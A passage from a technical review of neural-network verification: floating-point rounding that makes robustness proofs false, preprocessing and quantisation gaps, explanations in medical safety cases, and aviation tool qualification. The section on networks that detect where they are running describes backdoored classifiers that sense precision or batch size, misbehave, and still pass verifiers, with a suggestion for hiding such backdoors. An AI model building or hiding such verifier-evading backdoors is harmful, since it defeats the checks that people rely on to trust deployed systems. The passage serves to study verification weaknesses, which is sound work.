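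Programmers rarely choose the order in which numbers are added. Graphics processors split long sums into parts that run at the same time, and machine-learning libraries pick whichever algorithm is fastest. Ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways.

### The first false proofs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to show systematically that rounding can make a verifier's claims false. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small colour photographs, using a common method for making networks robust. They then looked for false answers from the verifier MIPVerify as follows:

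1. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change to the pixels would alter its class. Dimming it by less than another ten-millionth made the proof fail.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to another class.
3. They made tiny random changes to patches of that image and ran the real network each time, keeping any change that brought it closer to the other class.

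They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the same network in the PyTorch library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled this out. Of these 82 cases, 66 involved the photographs and 32 used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors. Some of the other attempts failed only because MIPVerify ran out of time.

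MIPVerify's solver also rounds, so some of these errors may come from the verifier rather than the network, but they would mislead a user either way.

CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones. The looser bounds kept it from producing false proofs in this test. Jia and Rinard could still make it produce one, but they had to build a network for the purpose.

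### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier could avoid its own rounding errors and still be wrong about the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. Let $f(x)$ be the margin between the right class and a rival in real arithmetic, and let $D$ be the set of inputs to check. A verifier is theoretically sound if it answers "proved" only when

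$$\forall x\in D.\ f(x)\ge 0$$

For a deployed network, let $\mathcal{E}$ be the environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the libraries and the order of operations. Let $r(x;\mathcal{E})$ be the set of all margins that the network might compute there, since the order can change from run to run. A verifier is practically sound if it answers "proved" only when

$$\forall x\in D_{\mathcal{E}}.\ \forall z\in r(x;\mathcal{E}).\ z\ge 0$$

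where $D_{\mathcal{E}}$ contains the inputs in $D$ that the machine can store.

Most work on rounding addresses the first kind. For instance, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a mode that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the range always contains the real-number result. The mode runs only on ordinary processors, and users can switch it off for speed. The exact arithmetic in the Imandra checker serves the same purpose. Neither accounts for rounding in the deployed network's own computations.

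Szász and colleagues prove this with short sums. A verifier that tracks ranges and computes $(1+1)+2^{24}$ never rounds, so it returns a range with the single value $2^{24}+2$. A network that computes $(2^{24}+1)+1$ rounds twice and gets $2^{24}$, which is outside that range. If the verifier adds in the same order as the network, its range contains the network's result.

A practically sound verifier must therefore use the actual order of the additions or allow for all possible orders. It would only need the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but there is no simple rule for finding them. Starting with the largest number does not always give the smallest sum. For $2^{24}$ and three copies of 1.25, it gives $2^{24}+6$, while starting with the small numbers gives $2^{24}+4$. Szász and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard, because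 other researchers have proved this for a very similar problem. A verifier could instead use looser bounds that are easier to compute.

### Networks that detect where they are running

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues took a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy and added a detector, a unit that computes a sum like the one above. Depending on the result, the network either works normally or shifts every answer by one class, which lowers its accuracy to 0.11%.

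They built one detector for precision and three for the order of operations. They ran the order detectors in eight settings, covering every combination of library (PyTorch or Flux), hardware (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, each on 100 images. In the table, $\omega$ is the point where floating-point numbers stop representing every whole number exactly, such as $2^{24}$ in single precision.

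| Detector | Sum | Network misbehaves if the result is | Settings where it misbehaved | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | $\omega+1-\omega$ | 0 | single precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | four times $\omega/4$, then 1, then four times $-\omega/4$, all repeated 15 times | not 0 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 times 1/256, then $\omega-\omega$ | 0 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
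| Order3 | 512 times 1, then $\omega-\omega$ | 0 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With Order1 in PyTorch on the graphics card, accuracy was 0.11% for single images and 98.11% for batches of ten. An engineer who tested the network in batches of ten would have missed the problem, and a car that processed images one at a time would have misclassified almost all of them.

The four rows are not equally strong evidence. Order1's sum is 15 in real arithmetic, so that network misbehaves there too, and even a theoretically sound verifier should catch it. Order3 did not misbehave in any setting, so a user who knows the exact hardware might reasonably ignore that result. Szász and colleagues reply that it is very hard to list the orders a complex system can use, so a verifier should cover them all.

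The result on numerical precision is the hardest to dismiss. Nine of the ten verifier configurations computed in double precision. They declared up to 97 of the 100 images robust, although the network failed in single precision, the format most networks use. The tenth, a version of β-CROWN, ran in single precision and did not detect that another network fails in double precision. That network also fails in real arithmetic, so this configuration was unsound even in theory.

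The four configurations that detected Order2 all belong to ERAN, a family of verifiers that widens its ranges to allow for rounding. Szász and colleagues attribute the detections to luck, because they can prove that the widened ranges sometimes exclude a possible result.

### Rounding in ordinary networks

One objection is that a weight of $2^{24}$ would not arise by accident in training. Szász and colleagues concede that their backdoors are "quite obvious to detect" and say that their aim was theoretical. They also suggest hiding the backdoors, for example by spreading the large weights over several layers.

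Jia and Rinard used networks that were not built to deceive, but they chose images that were as close as possible to failure. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also tested ordinary images. It examined a formally verified program that calculates exactly and uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input changes. The program certifies an image as robust to changes of up to distance $\varepsilon$ if the margin is greater than $L\varepsilon$. This test is cautious, and its caution alone might have been enough to offset rounding errors.

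Murray found 30 false certificates caused by rounding errors for each of three trained networks, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. An extensive search of the test images found none at the distances people use, from 0.141 to 0.3. The search could have missed some, but probably few, because most images passed by a wide margin and the rounding errors were tiny.

A small change to the network removes this protection. Murray added a million to every output of the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. In single precision, the large numbers cause much larger rounding errors. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certificates were provably false at the usual distance. For a network trained on photographs, the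 same change made at least 7.9% of the certificates false.

Rounding is therefore probably a minor risk for an ordinary single-precision network from a trusted developer, but it is a serious one when the developer has something to hide, like the bank that wants to disguise its reasons for refusing a loan. Most of the evidence is about single precision. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, Murray found false certificates for distances up to about 0.009.

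### What the remedies cost

A verifier can allow for every order of operations with a bound from numerical analysis. If $\mathrm{fl}$ marks the computed result of a sum of $n$ products, then

$$|\mathrm{fl}(w\cdot z)-w\cdot z|\le\bigl((1+u)^n-1\bigr)\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|\,|z_i|$$

whatever the order, where $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in single precision. This leaves out a minute extra term for numbers close to zero. For the Order3 detector the bound is about 1,028. The exact sum is 512, so a verifier using the bound would see that the result might be 0.

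Murray adds up such bounds layer by layer and certifies an image only if

$$\hat m(x)-L\varepsilon-(E_{\text{ctr}}+E_{\text{ball}})>0$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is the margin that the deployed network computes. $E_{\text{ctr}}$ limits the rounding error for the image itself, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ limits it for every input within distance $\varepsilon$. The new check rejected all the false certificates from the earlier experiments. It also rejected some that may well have been true:

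| Data | Certified in real arithmetic | Certified in single precision | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The results in the last column use the actual rounding error for each input, measured by running the same network in double precision. Certification takes a few milliseconds per input, but the method certifies nothing in half precision. It also assumes standard rounding, whereas the TensorFlow library replaces some extremely small numbers with zero in single precision. Murray extended the theory to cover this but has not checked that part in a proof assistant. The main theory has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, but the experiments use separate, unverified Python code.

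GPUPoly, an ERAN verifier for graphics cards, has a similar aim. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) claims that its bounds cover every rounding mode and order of execution, but require twice the memory and more than twice the operations. That claim looks doubtful because GPUPoly uses the widening technique that Szász and colleagues proved incomplete, though they did not test GPUPoly. Murray tested it, and the single-precision version certified almost nothing on four of five networks.

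Developers can instead fix the order of operations and have the verifier follow it exactly. Software for this exists, but according to *TAO* (2025), removing this kind of variation has a "non-trivial performance and engineering cost". The verifier also needs to know the order, which ONNX, the standard file format for neural networks, does not record. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that the usual program for running ONNX files does not let users fix the choice of algorithm.

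Verifying the network's actual code would account for both the order of operations and the rounding, but current tools can't verify much of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general software verifiers on 912 problems. In the basic configuration, ESBMC solved 162 problems, gave no wrong answers, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 but gave wrong answers on another 121.

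Integers avoid the problem because adding them in a different order gives the same result, as long as the numbers fit in memory. Jia and Rinard suggest a related method for floating-point hardware. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every value passed between layers is a multiple of another, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. For example, if that product is 0.01, the computed result is 0.3499, and the error is known to be below 0.005, the exact result must be 0.35, and the program can round to it.

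For a small controller, an integer network looks like the cleanest solution, although it is coarser and may be less accurate. It also needs different verification methods, because mainstream verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN represent networks with real numbers.

### Scaling, conversion and updates

Preprocessing, like rounding, can make the model analysed differ from the model in service. A network rarely receives data in the form people use to describe it. For example, a bank's program might subtract 30,000 from an applicant's income in euros and divide the result by 10,000 before passing it to the network. To prove that an income difference of 500 euros never changes a decision, the verifier has to check a difference of 0.05. If someone enters 0.005 by mistake, the resulting proof will be valid, but only for a difference of 50 euros.

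Daggitt and Kokke (2024), in *Vehicle*, call this the embedding gap, the gap between a requirement about real things and a property of the numbers in a network. If $e$ scales the inputs, $f$ is the network and $u$ turns its outputs back into decisions, the bank uses $u\circ f\circ e$ inside a larger program $s$. The proof then has three parts:

$$\Xi(f),\qquad \forall g.\ \Xi(g)\Rightarrow\Phi(u\circ g\circ e),\qquad \forall h.\ \Phi(h)\Rightarrow\Psi(s(h))$$

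First, a verifier proves $\Xi$, the property that contains 0.05. The second part of the proof shows that any network with this property meets the requirement in euros, $\Phi$, once the scaling is added. The third part shows that the whole program then does what the bank promised, $\Psi$. In the language Vehicle, the bank writes the requirement once, in euros, together with the scaling. Vehicle's compiler translates this into a query for the verifier and a version for the proof assistant Agda, where the bank can prove the third part.

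Vehicle does not check that the live program uses the scaling in the specification, and it does not account for rounding. Yes-or-no inputs cause a milder problem, because verifiers often let them take any value between 0 and 1 to avoid the much slower process of treating each answer as a separate case. An explanation proved sufficient over that whole range is also sufficient for 0 and 1 alone, but it may include unnecessary features.

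File conversion can change the network as well. Verifiers usually read an ONNX file, which developers create from the original network with software that nobody has proved correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that ONNX has no formal definition of its operations. The documentation describes convolution, the main operation in image networks, in a single sentence. A working group is now preparing a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems. The software that runs the converted network may then merge layers to save time, which changes the rounding again.

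Developers often store the finished network with 8-bit integers to make it smaller and faster, but a proof about the original does not carry over to the smaller version. Suppose a network approves a loan when $0.504a-0.5b$ is above zero. For $a=b=10$, the result is 0.04 and the network approves the loan. If the smaller version rounds its weights to steps of 0.01, the result is exactly zero and it refuses the loan. The bank has to verify the smaller version itself, or prove a limit on how far the two versions' outputs can differ.

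Like retraining, an update to a library or a graphics card can call for a new proof, even when the model file stays the same, since changing the batch size from one image to ten was enough to trigger a backdoor. A published commitment like the one in ExpProof would show that the weights had changed, but not that the order of addition had. The record of a proof should therefore also name the number format, library versions, hardware and batch size.

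### Explanations proved over the reals

Jia and Rinard, Szász and colleagues, and Murray tested claims about robustness, so applying their results to explanations is an inference. The inference is fairly direct, because the claim that an explanation is sufficient within some distance is a robustness claim with some of the pixels held fixed.

For the network with the precision detector, several verifiers "proved" that 97 of the 100 images kept their class under any pixel changes within a distance of 0.1. An explainer that used one of these verifiers would free every pixel and return an empty explanation. In single precision, the network gives almost all of those images the wrong digit. The user could discover this by comparing the explainer's prediction with the live network's. That comparison would not reveal errors like those Jia and Rinard found, where both versions can agree on the image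 itself and differ only on a neighbouring image.

Explanations may also be more exposed to rounding than ordinary robustness proofs. An explainer keeps freeing pixels until one more would let the class change, so the remaining margin can be small. As an illustration, suppose that freeing another pixel would lower the margin by 0.1, that rounding can change it by up to 0.000001, and that the remaining margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1. Rounding could then overturn about one explanation in 100,000. In half precision, where rounding errors are about 8,000 times as large, it could overturn about one in 12, so the risk may depend heavily on the number format.

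An explainer could guard against this by freeing a pixel only if the verifier proves a margin larger than the possible rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that a threshold chosen by guesswork guarantees nothing. For the networks that Murray's theory covers, $E_{\text{ball}}$ could provide a proper threshold, since it holds for every input within the distance, including those that differ only in the free pixels. Requiring this margin would sometimes make the explanations longer.

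The Coq explainer for monotonic classifiers is in a better position because it runs the deployed model instead of a real-number version of it. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a score that adds up features with positive weights stays monotonic in floating point if every run adds them in the same order. If the order varies, $2^{24}+1+1$ in single precision can come out as $2^{24}$ in one run and $2^{24}+2$ in another, and a higher input can get a lower score. A bank that relied on this explainer would have to use the same fixed order of addition for its live decisions and its explanations.

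## Explanations in the safety case for a medical system

An explainer can meet the first four of the six claims and still fail to help a patient, because a doctor may misread a correct explanation or act on a wrong prediction. Safety engineers must address both possibilities in the safety case, their evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

Teams need different things from an explanation, depending on the project. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* gives two examples. One team may have to explain accidents after they happen, for legal reasons. Another may be unable to accept a single accident, so it needs to understand the model well enough to predict the model's behavior.

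### Method, context and format

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, wrote a template for this part of a safety case. At the top is the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The team fills in the model, the kind of interpretability and the context, and then has to support three further claims:

- The method is right. It provides the kind of explanation that the top claim calls for, and it reflects the model faithfully enough.
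- The context is right. The explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right. The audience can understand the explanation, and it is relevant to them.

A diagnostic tool may have to explain each prediction as it makes it, while a self-driving car may only have to explain its decisions after an incident. A doctor in a clinic can't use an explanation that is only available to engineers in their office. Developers mostly need to understand the whole model, while users need to understand individual decisions.

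Of the six claims, claim 1 covers the kind of explanation, and the explanation's faithfulness depends on claims 2 to 4. Claim 5, that people draw the right conclusion, covers audience and format.

Ward and Habli ask that explanations be faithful enough to the model for their context, since many methods only approximate it. They also warn that an explanation that closely matches the model can still mislead. It may miss causal relationships, a quite different explanation may match the model equally well, and a small change in the input may produce a very different explanation. Proving an explainer correct does not remove all of these problems. The pump controller, for example, had two correct explanations.

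Ward and Habli fill in the template for a DeepMind system that detects eye disease with two neural networks. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of the tissues, and the other reads the map and recommends a diagnosis and a referral. Eye specialists also identify the tissues before they make a diagnosis. Ward and Habli therefore argue that the specialists can follow the system's logic, although nobody has explained either network. In the completed template, the audience is the specialists, the setting is the clinic, the explanation is given with each diagnosis, and the format is the tissue map.

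The map is faithful in one sense, because the second network works from it. A specialist who sees mislabelled tissue can reject the diagnosis. But if the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong, the map does not show what the second network did. Ward and Habli also infer from the similarity to normal practice that specialists will understand the maps, but they do not test this.

### Interpretability in AMLAS

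*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which Habli co-wrote, describes a test for this system. Clinicians are shown the maps without the diagnoses to find out whether they can interpret them.

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a procedure for building the safety case for a machine-learned component. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the team writes the matching part of the safety argument. Much of the work is turning requirements for the whole system into ones developers can measure on the model. For instance, a car must recognise pedestrians near a crossing. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

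Under AMLAS, performance and robustness requirements are compulsory, but interpretability counts as a safety requirement only if the team can link it to a safety outcome. The AMLAS argument has a place for such requirements, where Ward and Habli's template would fit. The rule is useful because it excludes claims such as "clinicians will trust the system more". A safety outcome would be that clinicians overrule more of the system's wrong predictions, which a hospital can test.

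Safety engineers can take human oversight into account when they set the requirements for the model, but they also have to consider automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Suppose a hospital will tolerate one uncorrected error in 1,000 predictions. If clinicians catch nine out of ten errors, the model can be wrong once in 100 predictions, but if they catch only half, it can be wrong only once in 500. Engineers who assumed the higher catch rate when the lower one was true would accept a model with five times too many errors, and the safety case would still look complete.

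Hawkins and colleagues accept formal proofs as evidence under two conditions. First, the team must justify that the formal property captures the safety requirement. Their example is a proof that an image keeps its class if no pixel changes by more than 0.06, which is little evidence of how well the system works in rain. Second, the team must show that the mathematical model in the proof represents the learnt model well enough. This second condition is close to claim 4, where proofs about real-number networks failed on real hardware, but the guidance does not develop it further.

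### Weaning patients from a ventilator

Patients who cannot breathe unaided need a ventilator, which pumps air through a tube in the windpipe. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient suffers discomfort and is more likely to develop complications such as pneumonia.

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents a partial safety case for a neural network that predicts whether a patient will be ready to come off the ventilator in the next hour. The network uses 25 features and was trained on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The safety requirement is that the prediction is "timely". The table lists the main claims, the evidence for each and what is missing. Jia and colleagues point out some of the gaps themselves.

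| Claim | Evidence | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The data are good enough | none in this argument | the whole branch |
| The choice of model balances performance and explainability | comparison of six kinds of model | – |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | training patients who most influenced one prediction | other training choices, more test patients |
| The software is correct | none in this argument | the whole branch |
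| Performance is adequate | the same comparison of models | an acceptable error rate |
| Predictions rest on sound clinical factors | ranking of the features | effects in individual patients |
| The model is robust | altered data for one patient | other patients, proof that no smaller change exists |

Jia and colleagues compared the models by the chance that each one ranks two patients correctly when one is ready and the other is not. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.923. Logistic regression, which is much easier to understand, scored 0.827, and a decision tree scored 0.808. The researchers would prefer an understandable model if it performed about as well, but here the gap was large enough to justify the network.

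The same scores are weaker evidence that the performance is adequate, because they show only that the network beats the alternatives. A hospital needs to know how many unready patients the network would classify as ready, which a score of 0.923 does not show. Judging adequacy would first require defining "timely" as a number, as AMLAS recommends.

#### Which patients to learn from

Some patients in the records needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal. Jia and colleagues were unsure whether to train on these patients, so they trained one network with them and a second without them. They then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. This patient needed to stay on the ventilator, and only the second network predicted this correctly.

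To find out why, they estimated the influence of each training patient $z$ on the error for the test patient:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the error that training minimises, $\hat\theta$ is the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error. The last factor measures how patient $z$'s error changes with the weights. Multiplying it by $-H^{-1}$ gives the shift in the weights from counting $z$ more heavily in training, and the first factor converts that shift into a change in the test patient's error. A positive result means that counting $z$ more heavily would make the prediction worse. The method avoids retraining the network without each patient in turn.

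Three of the 15 most harmful training patients were failures, meaning their tube had to go back in, and among the most influential failures, more did harm than good. Jia and colleagues therefore left out all the failures. Leaving them out also makes sense because the records count these patients as ready when some were not. But the explanation is weak evidence, because it concerns one test patient and three in 15 means little without the share of failures in the training data. The safety case should therefore report how the network performs on these patients, since doctors cannot identify them in advance and a false "ready" is most dangerous for them.

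#### Ranking the features

For the clinical claim, they used DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity for a reference patient and divides the difference among the features. The reference patient was artificial, with the lowest recorded value of every feature. Averaged over all patients, the most important features were the level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Clinicians consider these features important, and published checklists for weaning include them. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero, as expected.

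An average near zero can hide real effects, as it did with the pump controller's switch. A network that treated only the very oldest patients differently could also pass this check.

#### Changing one patient's data

To examine robustness, Jia and colleagues chose a 78-year-old woman as an example. The network's output for her was 0.93, and anything above 0.5 means that she should stay on the ventilator. They used DiCE, a program that looks for small, plausible changes to the data that reverse the prediction. It found three sets of changes, all of which include a successful trial of breathing without help, a different ventilator mode, and a lower setting for the pressure left in the lungs after each breath. Two of the sets each change two more features, and the third changes six more.

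The smallest sets DiCE found therefore contain five features, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign that this prediction is robust. However, DiCE's search doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, so a smaller one may exist. One set lowers the blood's oxygen saturation from 98 to 96 and raises the volume of each breath from 541 to 560, changes that seem too small to be necessary. Running the network once with only the three shared changes would show whether they are enough.

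Jia and colleagues suggest that clinicians could also use these results to see what would make a patient ready. This needs care because a clinician can change the ventilator's mode and pressure in moments, and the prediction might then move towards "ready" even though the patient's lungs are no better. They stress that the examples only draw attention to relevant information and do not recommend a treatment.

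### A proof in the robustness branch

The original argument supports robustness with the claims that DiCE was a reasonable choice and that its results show robustness for this patient. A formal explainer could provide evidence for a stronger claim, that every contrastive explanation for this patient contains at least five features. If that claim holds, no change to four or fewer features would turn "continue" into "ready", whatever the new values.

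If admission type, ethnicity, gender and age stay fixed, 21 features can change, and there are 5,985 ways to choose four of them. For each choice, the verifier has to prove that the prediction stays the same while those four features vary over their full ranges. These queries also cover all smaller sets. At a minute per query, this would take about four days.

The rewritten branch would read as follows:

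| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No change to four or fewer features reverses this patient's prediction | a certificate for each of the 5,985 answers, accepted by a proved checker |
| The network in the proof is the one on the ward | comparison of weights and input scaling, with an allowance for rounding |
| The ranges in the proof include every value that can occur | limits of the ward's equipment and past records |
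| Four features is the right threshold for this hazard | clinicians' review of how the data could go wrong |

A verifier would make the claim about this patient much stronger, because the engineers would know that no smaller change exists, not just that they had failed to find one. The choice of tool would also hardly matter, because two correct verifiers cannot produce contradictory results, whereas another search program might find a smaller change than DiCE did.

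The claims about performance and clinical factors do not change. The evidence still covers only one patient and does not show that the prediction is right. If a patient is ready but the network predicts "continue", robustness means that small changes to the input will not correct the mistake.

The verifier might also find a smaller change that reverses the prediction, and the reversal could be medically correct. A patient who has just managed to breathe without help may be ready, so a network that changed its prediction for that reason alone would not be fragile. The number of features that must change is therefore a poor measure of robustness here. A better claim would be that no error within the accuracy of the instruments reverses the prediction. Checking this takes one query per patient, because a single query can cover errors in all the readings at once. Engineers could run it for every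 patient in the test data and report the share for whom the claim is proved. Dong and colleagues describe how to combine similar local evidence with data on how often each kind of input occurs to estimate how often the classifier will fail.

A proof could also improve the clinical branch. One query can establish that, with the other 22 features fixed, no change of ethnicity, gender or age would alter a given patient's prediction. For that patient, this is stronger evidence than an average close to zero.

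The largest gap is that the network had no record of operation when Jia and colleagues wrote. Data from operation is one of the seven families into which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence in such safety cases. Others include formal methods and expert judgement. Jia and colleagues say that their evidence does not justify using the network on patients, and that such systems will often need clinical trials.

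### Clinicians and wrong predictions

In the ventilation case, clinical judgement is supposed to connect the explanation with safety. A clinician who sees that the network relied on the wrong things should ignore the network's output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised study published in JAMA in December 2023.

The study included hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and examination results, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. Two cases, shown without AI, provided the baseline. Six included AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the predictions with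 explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed this:

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations changed the clinicians' accuracy by about two points, which was not statistically significant. The study could not rule out a benefit of up to 7.2 points, but even that would have left the clinicians less accurate than without any AI.

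The explanations revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians still did not recover the lost accuracy. The failure was in claim 5, so a proof of claims 2 to 4 would not have prevented it.

A formal explanation might do better. Clinicians can easily overlook a highlighted bone, but a formal explainer could in principle report that the model would predict pneumonia for this patient whatever the lungs looked like, which is much harder to ignore. Another trial, with wrong predictions among the cases, would have to test whether such a report changes what clinicians do.

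Later evidence is no more encouraging. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, and to 88.5% when explanations were added. The second increase was not statistically significant. It amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875, and some may have come from looking at the scan a third time.

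Other studies in the review measured opinions. In one survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM, another method that highlights parts of an image, highly for trust and ease of understanding. In an experiment with 118 non-experts, explanations that showed an altered image scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME and another method that highlights regions. These results do not show that anyone caught an error, and more trust would be harmful if it extended to wrong predictions.

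*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but all the advice in the study was correct, so participants could improve simply by agreeing with it more often. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have different effects. A safety case depends on what happens when the advice is wrong, so a hospital should not assume that explanations help clinicians catch errors unless a study has included wrong advice.

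### Single decisions and whole models

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanations of single decisions offer clinicians false hope. They object that a highlighted region shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that part did. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of lung may assume that the model responded to the same shadow the doctor noticed, when it may have responded to something else in the patch, so the explanation reassures the doctor without justifying the decision. They recommend validating the model thoroughly on patients from inside and outside the hospital that developed it.

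Jia and colleagues accept that current explanations describe what a model does without showing that it is right to do so. They argue that explanations should not be expected to show this alone, because the evaluation requires clinical judgement. In their view, most uses of explanations come before deployment, when developers use them to find faults and regulators, hospital managers and insurers can use them to decide whether to accept the model.

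The reply is a weak defence of explanations at the bedside, because it relies on clinical judgement to make up for a biased model, and Jabbour and colleagues found that it did not. The reply is much stronger for developers and auditors. A clinician sees one X-ray, has a patient waiting and has to decide whether a highlighted bone means anything. An auditor has time to look at a thousand explanations, notice that the model keeps using the bones of patients over 80, check this by testing the model separately on older patients, and send it back for retraining.

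Developers can still fool themselves, especially when an explanation confirms what they expected. The feature ranking in the ventilation case agreed with clinical opinion, but Jia and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on a model with a known fault. If the faulty model's ranking had looked equally sensible, the agreement would have been poor evidence that the real model was sound. The choice of explanation method is also unsettled. Jia and colleagues cite one evaluation that two methods for explaining image models both passed, and another in which only one of the two stood out as reliable.

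Jia and colleagues cite a common objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. This objection applies to LIME's linear model, which imitates the classifier, but not to formal explanations. An abductive explanation states a single fact, which can be exactly true even if it gives no information about most other patients.

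A formal explanation only describes how the model behaves. If sedation and airway pressure guarantee a prediction of "ready", a doctor still has to decide whether they should. An auditor can raise this question for many patients at once, for example by using a formal explainer to find everyone whose prediction could depend on age and asking intensive-care specialists to review those cases.

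## What transport certifiers ask of explanations and tools

Aviation regulators examine both a product and the tools engineers use to build and test it, because a faulty test program can let a dangerous error reach an aircraft. Under their rules, the evidence required for an explainer depends on how engineers use its output.

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, written jointly by the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It sorts software into levels by the worst effect an error could have. An error could be catastrophic at level A, cause serious injuries at level B, or significantly reduce safety margins at level C, while at level D it would only inconvenience the crew. A companion document, DO-330, covers software tools, and a supplement, DO-333, covers formal methods.

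### How DO-330 grades a tool

If a tool replaces, shortens or automates a step that the standard requires, and nobody verifies its output, engineers have to qualify it. This means showing the regulator that they can rely on the tool in that project. The consultant Frédéric Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, lists three criteria for the harm a tool could do:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error. A program that generates code from a design is an example.
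- Criterion 2: the tool performs a check and could miss an error, and engineers use its result to justify dropping or reducing some other step.
- Criterion 3: the tool performs a check and could miss an error, but engineers claim nothing beyond that check.

DO-178C relies on several checks to catch the same error, as Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains. Engineers who drop one of them need more confidence in the tool that remains. The criterion and the software's level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL):

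| Tool level | When it applies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TQL-1 | criterion 1, software level A | roughly what the aircraft's software itself needs, with tests of every outside library function the tool uses |
| TQL-2 | criterion 1, level B | roughly what the software needs, with a review of how the tool uses outside libraries |
| TQL-3 | criterion 1, level C | roughly what the software needs |
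| TQL-4 | criterion 1, level D; criterion 2, levels A and B | requirements for every function of the tool, details of its architecture, and checks that it meets the requirements |
| TQL-5 | criterion 2, levels C and D; criterion 3, levels A to D | mainly the user's own tests |

For TQL-5, the users write down what they need from the tool, then install and test it where they will use it. They also review whether the written needs cover everything they want to claim, and whether any known bug affects them. The tool's developer does not have to supply anything. This process would have forced PyXAI's users to state whether an explanation consists of features or conditions, the question behind much of the dispute over PyXAI's errors.

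Cofer (2015), an engineer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, argued in *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* that formal-methods researchers imagine a much higher standard for verification tools than regulators set. He worried that raising the regulators' standard would discourage engineers from using the tools at all.

### What DO-333 requires of a proof

Proofs had replaced some tests in aviation before DO-333 appeared in 2011. Military Embedded Systems reports that in 2002 Airbus proved detailed software requirements for the A380 airliner instead of running unit tests, which check small pieces of code one at a time.

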